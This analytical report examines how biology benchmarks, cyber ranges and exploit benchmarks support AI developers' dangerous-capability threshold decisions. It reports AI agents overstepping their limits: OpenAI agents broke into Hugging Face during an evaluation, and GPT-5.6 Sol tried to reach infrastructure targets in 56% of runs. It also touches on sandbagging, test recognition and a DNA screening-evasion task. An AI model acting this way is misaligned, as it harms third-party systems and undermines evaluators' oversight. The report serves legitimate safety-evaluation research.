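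Analysts have begun to build larger networks for cyber risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines a baseline without AI with estimates of how AI changes each step of an attack, using performance on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks as indicators. The earlier pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* starts from a 25% chance that an attacker without AI successfully creates malware. It concluded that the AI systems of the time raised this chance slightly, while one that solved all of Cybench would provide meaningful assistance. The first conclusion is out of date, but the approach is useful because a decision-maker can do more with the probability of a harmful event than with a percentage of captured flags.

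Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for cyber thresholds because analysts can use them to combine benchmark scores, expert opinion and reports of real attacks, and can update them as the evidence changes. They also note that the networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial success, and need continual revision as attackers and defenders adapt. They add that there is no dataset of AI-enabled disasters for checking the results, and that even an accurate probability wouldn't settle how much risk is tolerable, which they consider a question for society rather than statistics.

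The numbers that connect a benchmark score to an attacker's success still come mostly from expert judgment. Including this warrant explicitly in a network makes it easier to challenge but doesn't provide backing for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests that analysts could test their network by using it to predict the result of a cyber uplift study and registering the prediction before the study begins. It also warns that poor elicitation or sandbagging could make many risk estimates too low at once, since they all depend on the same evaluations. This is the same problem as the faulty set-up in the small example, but it affects more estimates.

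### What a finite number of tests can establish

Some thresholds concern events that may be rare in testing, such as an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a developer can learn when no such event occurs. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, writes about tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the mathematics also applies to repeated attempts at a capability. If the event has probability *p*₁ under the worrying hypothesis and *p*₀ under the reassuring one, then *n* independent tests without the event multiply the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

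[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

If all 520 tests are clean, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean tests in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

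For a cyber threshold, a developer needs hundreds of tests to rule out even a 1% success rate. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 299 independent attempts in a row, so a developer who sees 299 straight failures can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The same result would not rule out a rate of 0.5%, which could still be enough for an attacker with thousands of targets. The tests must also be independent, because ten versions of the same task may provide little more evidence than one.

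A test that better separates capable systems from incapable ones can provide much more evidence than a larger test. If capable systems solve a task 90% of the time and incapable ones 10% of the time, a single failure divides the odds of capability by 9. In Kaur's comparison, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 tests at the 0.1% rate would give. But if incapable systems solve the task 85% of the time, five failures divide the odds by only 7.6. A high success rate among capable systems is therefore not enough, because the evidence comes from the difference between the two groups.

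A success is far more informative than a failure when the question is whether a system can do something at all. Kaur points out that one reproduced result can establish that it can, while even after a long series of failures, a better method might have worked. If evaluators would wrongly confirm a success only 1% of the time, a confirmed success can multiply the odds that the system has the capability by up to 100. On easy question sets, by contrast, failures provide most of the information.

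## Choosing tasks that repair weak links

When rescoring saved work products can't repair a weak link, the evaluators have to change what they ask the AI system to do, what they collect from it, or the conditions it works under. If the tasks are already good but nobody knows whether success on them predicts anything else, the evaluators need to study that relationship instead of adding tasks.

| Broken link | Change | Main cost | What it leaves open |
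|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability, such as laboratory work in a question set | Add tasks that require the capability | Expert time to write tasks and set baselines | How the capability combines with the others |
| Thin work product, such as a letter or a flag | Collect a script, design, log or physical sample, and score its parts | Scoring rules for many possible solutions | Whether a good product reflects the intended skill or a general one, such as coding |
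| Unrealistic condition, such as a network without defenders | Build the condition into the task | Infrastructure and containment | Conditions that the designers did not think of |
| Unsupported warrant, such as an untested step from answers to laboratory success | Compare task scores with results outside the test | Participants, money and months of work | Whether the relationship holds for later AI systems and for hazardous tasks |

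Developers can easily put effort into the wrong repair. For example, replacing multiple-choice questions with written protocols gives graders much more to score, but it doesn't help a developer whose main uncertainty is whether good protocols help novices.

### Biology tasks with richer work products

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) asks AI agents for working files instead of answers. The three tasks are to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join, disguise an order from the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, and program a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Software checks each file against several criteria and gives partial credit. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* lists the criteria for the robot task as correct volumes, suitable equipment, correct transfers and correct incubation.

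The researchers ran eight AI systems ten times on each task. They also paid biologists with a PhD or similar experience to attempt the tasks, for a total of 175 hours.

| Task | AI systems' mean scores | Experts' mean score | AI systems with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.33 | 8, although 3 refused at least half the time |
| Evading screening | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.22 | 4 |
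| Programming the robot | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.20 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every system they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For screening evasion, this conclusion can apply to only four of the eight systems, because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had five hours per task and had to write code, whereas biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several expert submissions and suggest letting experts use their usual tools in future. SecureBio considers screening evasion the more informative comparison because it depends more on biological creativity. The scores are therefore good evidence that AI agents can do this work in code, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than the experts.

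The paper sets out seven principles for such benchmarks:

1. Measure capabilities that someone could misuse.
2. Test AI systems as agents with tools.
3. Cover diverse capabilities.
4. Cover the steps of a path to harm.
5. Score objectively and reproducibly.
6. Make the test quick to run on new systems.
7. Include human baselines with precise specifications.

In ECD terms, these principles cover the proficiency model, the task model and the scoring rules. None of them requires evidence that a high score predicts success outside the benchmark.

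Liu and colleagues collected some backing for the robot task. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of a real robot, the instructions for a commercial kit, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model wrote the scripts, and a human assistant ran them and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in simulation, probably because it kept correcting its script until the script ran, whereas in the benchmark it did not always check its work.

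Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level. The DNA came from the kit, so the experiment didn't test whether fragments designed by an AI system would assemble. The experiment supports the inference that a good script leads to a successful run when an assistant who can set up the robot is present.

In the proficiency model for OpenAI's High biology threshold, the DNA tasks provide evidence about acquisition. The robot task concerns laboratory technique, but it also suggests changing the proficiency model, because a robot could do some of the physical work that the novice would otherwise have to learn. The novice would still need to get access to the robot and load it correctly. Since the threshold doesn't specify what equipment the novice has, the developer would have to decide whether using a robot counts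 toward meeting it.

### Testing agents on biological design tools

SecureBio's ABLE benchmark covers a longer piece of work, using specialised software to redesign a protein. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into one planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan. Seven of the 15 AI systems, including several of the newest, refused everything, so the best score in the sample is weak evidence of what the best available system can do. Only Gemini 3 Pro achieved what Cai and colleagues call "workflow success", meaning at least one perfect score in ten runs on each of the eight tasks.

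This is less impressive than it sounds, because multiplying Gemini's success rates on the eight tasks, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives a 2.7% chance of a perfect result on all of them in a single pass. Ten tries per task would raise that chance a lot, but only if the user could tell which try was right. The software also supplied the correct results of earlier steps, so mistakes couldn't carry over. However, real work may not require a perfect score at every step.

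The logs changed how some systems' scores should be interpreted. Kimi K2, for example, often stopped before using its tools, and excluding those runs raised its score for operating the design software from 0.48 to 0.96. The 11 experts averaged 0.86 on this task. They did worse than the leading AI systems at planning, where they had only an hour, and at choosing between finished designs. ABLE does not cover installing the software or testing the proteins in a laboratory.

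*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) examined the earlier stages of such work. The seven AI systems tested mostly scored around 80% or more when asked which tool performs a given function, but roughly 30% to 70% when the question described a biological project, partly because they refused some questions. In the practical tasks, agents had to navigate the code of two tools and produce a prediction or a design. Most could do this, but not reliably.

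Many failures came from a single slip, such as a protein sequence of the wrong length. Lee and colleagues think that a diligent user who asked follow-up questions could have prevented many of them. An unassisted failure is therefore weak evidence that the system would be no use when the threshold is about helping people. The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the prompts to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More detail didn't reliably help, and in one set of tasks the agents did worse with it. A written prompt is a poor substitute for an expert, though, because an expert can react to what the agent does.

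Adding tools can introduce a new rival explanation for failure, because an agent that knows the biology may be unable to operate the software. *Same Biology, Different Scores* describes AI systems that refused questions when they had tools but answered them without tools, and warns that coding tools can worsen performance on tasks that mainly need reasoning. An evaluator can check for both problems by asking the same biological question with and without tools.

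*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) makes a different criticism, that earlier agentic biology tests either measure knowledge or use tools only for steps at the edge of the harmful task. These tests are indeed limited as evidence about design, but a test closer to the harmful task would be more dangerous to build and publish.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called The Last Ones to test whether agents can combine the skills that capture-the-flag tasks test separately. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

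AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first system to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no system had solved that range before.

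Counting completed steps is more informative than counting finished attacks. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but averaged 16 of its 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and measures progress as the agent uses more computing power, up to 100 million tokens (the units of text an AI system processes).

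An agent that gets stuck partway through a chain never attempts the later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of Cooling Tower, so its failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, which the range was meant to test. AISI notes that it can't tell from progress alone whether an agent lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long attack. Starting some runs just after the difficult step would help separate these explanations. An agent that then did well probably lacked only the skill for that step, while one that soon got stuck again would have a broader problem.

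By July, two newer systems had almost completed The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Mythos 5. By then, AISI had started building harder ranges. In December it published results for Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

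Zero Energy has no planted route through its network, and the agents were given only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the objective in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's strong performance on The Last Ones therefore didn't predict success against a hardened network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra systems devised techniques that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

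The table compares the ranges with the attack condition of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold.

| What the condition requires | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained operation | Yes, over 32 steps | Yes, over many hours |
| Lateral movement | Yes | Yes |
| Initial access | No, the agent starts with access to the network | Partly, since a router error let agents bypass the outer machines |
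| Strategy | Limited, because the designers planted the route | Yes, the agent has to find its own route |
| Hardened targets | No | Mostly, but with one Windows protection off and older security updates |
| Adaptation to defences | No defensive software and no penalty for triggering alerts | Automatic protection on each machine, but nobody who responds |

AISI calls its estimate "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for performance on this range, since better supporting software or a larger budget could have helped the agents. But the agents might do worse against real companies, which may have a security team watching the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the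 results don't show that an AI system could evade a capable security team. He also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The next repair is to add defenders who respond. Running the same range with and without a security team would isolate the team's effect. PACEbench's firewall tasks couldn't isolate the effect of firewalls in this way. If agents succeeded in 9 of 10 undefended runs and 2 of 10 defended ones, the difference would be evidence about how well they adapt to defences. The evaluators should also record how far each agent got before the defenders noticed it, because some attackers need only a short time inside a network.

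### Linking cheap tests to expensive ones

None of these tasks shows how much an AI system helps a person, which is called uplift. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" would use a few expensive trials to find cheap test items that predict it. SecureBio suggests comparing systems as well as individual failures. If one AI system guides participants around a common laboratory mistake and another doesn't, the first should score higher on an item about that mistake. Larger differences in item scores should also go with larger differences in uplift.

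Researchers could start with logs they already have. A reader of SecureBio's post proposed searching the chats from an existing laboratory trial for failures that followed bad advice, then checking whether a newer AI system would have given better advice. This would cost little. But once the newer system gave a different answer, the participant would have asked different questions, so nobody can know how the rest of the attempt would have gone.

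A trial designed to test the link could work as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

1. Two biologists read the logs of an earlier trial without knowing which participants succeeded. They mark each point where someone got stuck and write test items about it, using the participant's own vague description of the problem.
2. The researchers choose four AI systems that score 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on these items.
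3. They randomly assign 500 novices to the four systems, 125 to each. Every novice gets one day to diagnose and fix a harmless laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the scorers don't know who used which system.
4. Before the trial, the researchers register the prediction that novices will succeed 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, in the same order.

Each 20-point rise in the item score should therefore add 10 points to the success rate. The researchers also have to decide in advance how weak the relationship can be before the items stop being useful, for example half the predicted strength, or 5 points per step. The standard error of the estimated rise is about

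√[0.25 / (125 × 5)] = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. Here 0.25 is roughly the variance of a single success or failure, and 5 measures how far apart the four systems are, counted in steps of 20 points. An estimate above 8.3 points would support the link, because its one-sided 95% confidence limit would be above 5. An estimate below 1.7 would refute it, and anything in between would leave the question open. If the true rise is 10 points, the trial has about an 80% chance of supporting the link. If there is no relationship at all, it has about the same chance of refuting it.

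Four AI systems provide only four data points, however many people use each. One of them might help novices more for a reason the items don't capture, such as asking better questions. Predicting the result for a new system is a more demanding test. If a fifth system scores 80% on the items, novices using it should succeed about 55% of the time. With 125 people in this arm, a result outside roughly 45% to 65% would count against the link, even if the first four systems had fitted it perfectly.

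With the fifth arm, the trial would need about 5,000 hours of participants' time, compared with up to 24,000 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A day's work on a single fault is much less realistic than eight weeks in a laboratory, but it makes success common enough to measure. To calculate uplift from the success rates, the researchers would also need a control arm without AI.

Another reader of SecureBio's post suggested a cheaper intermediate test. People with and without AI would work through a realistic scenario on paper and write a protocol, which a trusted practitioner would then try in a laboratory. This would show whether the advice is sound, but not whether a novice could follow it.

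AISI's results include a rough test of a similar link in cyber security. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. Anyone judging by the short tasks would therefore have overestimated DeepSeek's ability to carry out a long attack. AISI treats the comparison as weak evidence because there are few ranges, but the result is a good reason to check a link separately for different families of AI systems.

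A link can also weaken after researchers have established it. The items would describe the mistakes of older AI systems, while newer systems may fail in other ways. If developers train on the items, scores could rise without the systems helping novices any more than before. The researchers would need to keep some items private and repeat the trial from time to time.

### Secrecy, price and containment

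More realistic tasks are often more dangerous to publish. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for screening evasion, Cai and colleagues conceal the pathogen and the scoring details, and Lee and colleagues keep their questions about tool selection private. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks support the claims. SecureBio suggests sharing private tasks with independent auditors and publishing detailed descriptions of the methods. A developer could use ECD to divide the material, publishing the proficiency model, the general task template and the types of scoring rule, and showing the specific tasks only to auditors.

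Refusals also restrict testing, since outside evaluators may be unable to run hazardous tasks on the newest systems. The developer can give them a version without safeguards, but must then trust them with it.

Benchmarks cost far less than uplift trials, and some improvements to them are cheap. The expert baselines for ABC-Bench cost about $7,000 in pay, at $200 per task. A developer who doubts them could recruit more experts or let them use their own tools without adding much to the budget. Running a cyber range is also cheap, as AISI reports a cost of about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6.

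Building a range takes the most work, and the range may not stay useful for long. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and an AI system solved it the first time AISI used it. It was still worth building because it separated the two Astra systems from GPT-5.6 Sol and provided evidence about hardened networks that The Last Ones could not. But AISI will need a harder test to distinguish between systems that can already solve Zero Energy.

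Realistic cyber tests also need strong containment, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. AISI has reported an incident of its own, in an exercise with seven AI systems and 122 runs, all isolated in virtual machines. Evaluators can reduce the risk by watching every run and cutting the cyber range off from the internet, although blocking the internet can make a system look weaker than it is.

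## Auditing three threshold decisions

A developer has to make a threshold decision with the results available when a system is nearly ready, even if the tasks are not ideal. It can conclude that the system has reached the threshold, that the system has not reached it, or that it cannot rule out that the system has. The three decisions below include all of these verdicts. Anthropic could not rule out a biological threshold for Claude Opus 4, and it later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached one such threshold but not the next. OpenAI first could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, then concluded that the system had it.

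### Claude Opus 4: a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Its policy required these safeguards for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That criterion is close to the current CB-1 threshold. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the system gave such help.

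| Part of the argument | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic cannot rule out that the system has reached the threshold |
| Evidence cited | A trial of acquisition planning, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and question sets |
| Warrant | Implied: a system that improves plans and answers hard questions might also help people succeed |
| Rival explanations addressed | Refusals, by removing safeguards in the trial; biased grading, partly, by using outside graders |
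| Gap left | No laboratory work, and a cut-off in the trial that no score may be able to reach |

The acquisition trial was a small uplift study. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude without its safeguards. Two contracting companies supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps of acquisition.

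The work product is therefore a written plan, and the observable is its rubric score. In the proficiency model for the biology threshold, this score is evidence about acquisition and some ideation. Unlike a score on a question set, it also reflects how well people used the AI system's help. But nobody tried to carry out a plan, so inferring successful acquisition from a better plan needs a separate warrant.

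A more basic problem is that the cut-off may be impossible to reach. Anthropic regarded a fivefold uplift over an internet-only score of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg ask whether this means the assisted group would have to score 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, but if the maximum is 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold.

Ho and Berg also try to reconstruct a second figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, as the gain divided by the assisted score. With this formula, a fivefold uplift gives (125 − 25)/125 = 0.8, but a perfect score gives only (100 − 25)/100 = 0.75, so the second figure is also unattainable.

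If no score can reach the cut-off, falling short of it is not evidence of anything, because a system that made every participant's plan perfect would fall short just as a useless one would. The likelihood ratio for this result is 1, so the developer's belief should not change. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, raises the same objection and includes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and that Anthropic measures uplift in several ways.

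This flaw would have been serious if Anthropic had used the trial to clear the system. It matters less for the decision Anthropic made, which didn't require the trial result to reach the cut-off. The simplest fix would be to set the cut-off as an assisted score, such as 80%, and explain why plans of that quality would be dangerous.

Small groups make the ratio imprecise too. Suppose nine people in each group write separate plans, individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the assisted group averages 60%. The standard error of the control group's average is then 6.7 points. If the control group averages 25%, the uplift is 2.4, but it would be 3.3 if that average were one standard error lower and 1.9 if it were one standard error higher. Any cut-off expressed as a ratio to a low baseline is similarly sensitive to error in the baseline.

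The other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that Anthropic's red-teamers, experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4, noted substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition pathway, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Both findings can be true, since a system can be very helpful with one step and ruin another. They support "cannot rule out" better than either firmer verdict.

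Anthropic also described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because its system had outscored human experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8% and stronger systems could still score much higher.

Anthropic's argument also inferred uplift in the world from uplift in a test. In a passage Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic says it is unsure how the two are related and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. This is the measurement model an auditor would most like to see. Ho and Berg still consider the decision largely justified, because the evidence made the risk plausible even though it did not demonstrate it. That seems right, since the safeguards were the cautious choice and none of the gaps above is a reason to think the system harmless.

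### Claude Mythos 5.1: one threshold reached, the next not

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce experts in developing novel ones. These two judgements rest on quite different arguments.

| Part of the argument | CB-1 reached | CB-2 not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | The system can't replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need |
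| Evidence cited | Earlier Claude systems already treated as CB-1 | Red-teaming by experts and non-experts, plus automated tasks |
| Warrant | Implied: a more capable successor helps at least as much | Implied: experts would recognise a substitute for an expert |
| Rival explanations addressed | Few, since the verdict keeps existing safeguards in place | Lack of tools, by providing a graphics processor and software for a design task |
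| Gap left | No measured size of the uplift | Few experts, possible under-elicitation and no outside assessment |

The CB-1 half of the decision mostly carries over from earlier systems. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as likely crossed, partly because that system could give specific, actionable information that might help even experts. Anthropic has since treated several systems as CB-1. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the system posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and kept the ASL-3 protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8.

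Inheriting a decision from an earlier system works well for a threshold that earlier systems have reached. If Anthropic keeps the safeguards on for a more capable successor, a mistake causes only some unnecessary friction. Inheritance works less well for a threshold that earlier systems have not reached. Suppose Anthropic is 90% confident that one system is below CB-2, and 90% confident that the next is no more dangerous. If these judgements are independent, then without other evidence they guarantee only about 81% confidence that the next system is below CB-2. One more such comparison lowers the guarantee to 73%. A developer therefore needs new evidence from time to time.

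The starting point, the judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, was also "much less clear" than for previous systems, according to a copy of the Mythos 5 system card, *Claude Fable 5*.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside audit of the CB-2 half. The reviewers agree the system probably does not cross the threshold, but they think the conclusion depends too much on a few people's opinions. In the red-teaming exercises, the system fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideation and well-calibrated technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

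Red-teaming suits CB-2 in that an expert can ask follow-up questions and notice whether the system suggests a good idea or merely repeats the literature, which no question set records. The work products are the conversations, and the observables are the experts' ratings. But a small panel can miss a capability. If each expert has a 50% chance of noticing it, three independent experts will all miss it 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ten. Experts with similar backgrounds will tend to miss the same things, so the real error rate could be higher.

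The exercises also lack the comparison with a human specialist that CB-2 calls for. Without it, ratings of the AI system depend on each expert's own idea of how good a specialist would be. A panel could instead read advice from a specialist and the AI system without knowing which was which, and rate how much each piece would help a team.

Under-elicitation could also explain one of the automated results. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, people could work for two to three hours. The AI system had a graphics processor, one million tokens and up to two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources. They price the tokens at $50 and the experts' time at $150 to $250 an hour. Those prices alone would make the ratio 6 to 15, but including the cost of the processor would lower it. The reviewers suggest that Anthropic could show how the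 score changes as the system gets more tokens, which would be a sensible check whatever the exact ratio. If the score had stopped rising well before one million tokens, the token limit would not explain a poor result.

The reviewers' strongest complaint is that no third party assessed the chemical and biological evidence before release, though outside organisations did examine other risks. They don't ask Anthropic to publish hazardous material, and an assessor with access to the private data could publish only conclusions, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. For evidence that is mostly expert opinion, an outside assessment would help more than publishing another score.

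The notes in *RSP Evaluations* also say that since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This change makes sense when so many tests are saturated, but it makes an audit harder because no single result would have changed the verdict.

### GPT-6 Astra: the evidence for a Critical verdict

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased system. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all agentic uses of the system, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

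| Part of the argument | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | First "cannot rule out" Critical, then "meets" it |
| Evidence cited | Benchmarks of exploit development, expert-led tests on real software, and tests by the security company Irregular |
| Warrant | Largely direct: a system that builds new exploits for real, hardened software can do so |
| Rival explanations addressed | Memory of published flaws, with a newer benchmark; expert guidance, by forbidding experts to contribute ideas |
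| Gap left | How many hardened systems count as "many", and how often the system failed |

The benchmarks test a narrower skill than the threshold describes. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. The AI agent receives the flawed source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It has to turn the flaw into an exploit with the program's normal defences switched on.

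The work products are the programs the agent submits. Software runs them against untouched copies of V8 and checks for 16 capabilities in five groups, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each check uses fresh random values over three rounds, and the agent has to pass every round, so lucky successes and copied values are unlikely to earn credit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, none of which received credit.

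A few results from May 2026 show that the graded score is a clear improvement on a flag. Each entry is the number of the 41 flaws on which the system demonstrated at least one capability in the group during three attempts of up to 300 turns each.

| System | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8's sandbox | Gained access beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
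| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the last column alone, GPT-5.5 would look the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, but the earlier columns show that it got much further. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's command-line software, so its last-column result depended slightly on the set-up.

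OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds in running the attacker's code, so a perfect score requires only one such success per flaw. A system with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would get a perfect score across all 41 flaws about 27% of the time, since (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 0.27.

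OpenAI also warns that Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated its score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Lee and Brumley's random values can't prevent this because the exploit was real, even though it wasn't evidence about the intended flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra ran its own code far more often on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

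*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software: ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system). The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark. The original set has 898 tasks, and OpenAI used an updated version with 869. In each task, an agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a protected flag. A second AI agent then reads the log to check that the attack used the intended flaw.

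This second step lowers the counts considerably. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, with 157 through the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked the two judging agents against human experts on 58 logs. One agent agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56, so their judgments are probably reliable.

The other 90 flags count as failures on ExploitGym, but they may be better evidence for the Critical threshold than the 120 successes. A success shows the system can exploit a flaw somebody else has found. Some of the failures show an agent finding a different flaw by itself, which is closer to what the threshold means by "identify". An analyst would first have to remove cases in which the agent remembered a published flaw. Two claims may need opposite scoring rules for the same work product, which is another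 reason to keep logs.

ExploitGym's main results come from targets with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Claude Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. A high score in the default condition is therefore weak evidence of ability against hardened targets. OpenAI reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which is good evidence of progress but not enough to determine whether Astra meets the threshold.

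Cheating could also explain Astra's scores, since OpenAI's earlier agents broke into Hugging Face while running ExploitGym. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also kept the later ExploitGym runs offline. An agent might behave well because it recognises such a test, but Astra's result and the offline runs make cheating a less likely explanation for its scores.

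### Matching the tests to the clauses

The expert-led tests most closely match the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, finished builds and standard research tools, then left it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. It could search the web and run up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or directions.

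Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular's tests were broader. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a suite of real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The table compares this evidence with the threshold's two alternative conditions.

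| Clause of the Critical threshold | Best evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify zero-day flaws | Unknown flaws in a browser, an operating system and V8 | Little |
| Develop functional exploits | Working attacks on the browser and operating system | Reliability on other machines and versions |
| All severity levels | Full compromise of a browser; access to arbitrary data in a cloud database | No breakdown by severity |
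| Many hardened critical systems | Two expert-led targets, plus successes on browsers, phones and databases in Irregular's tests | No definition of "many"; disagreement about "hardened" |
| Without human intervention | Experts contributed no ideas | They did tell Astra that it had to adapt its first browser attack |
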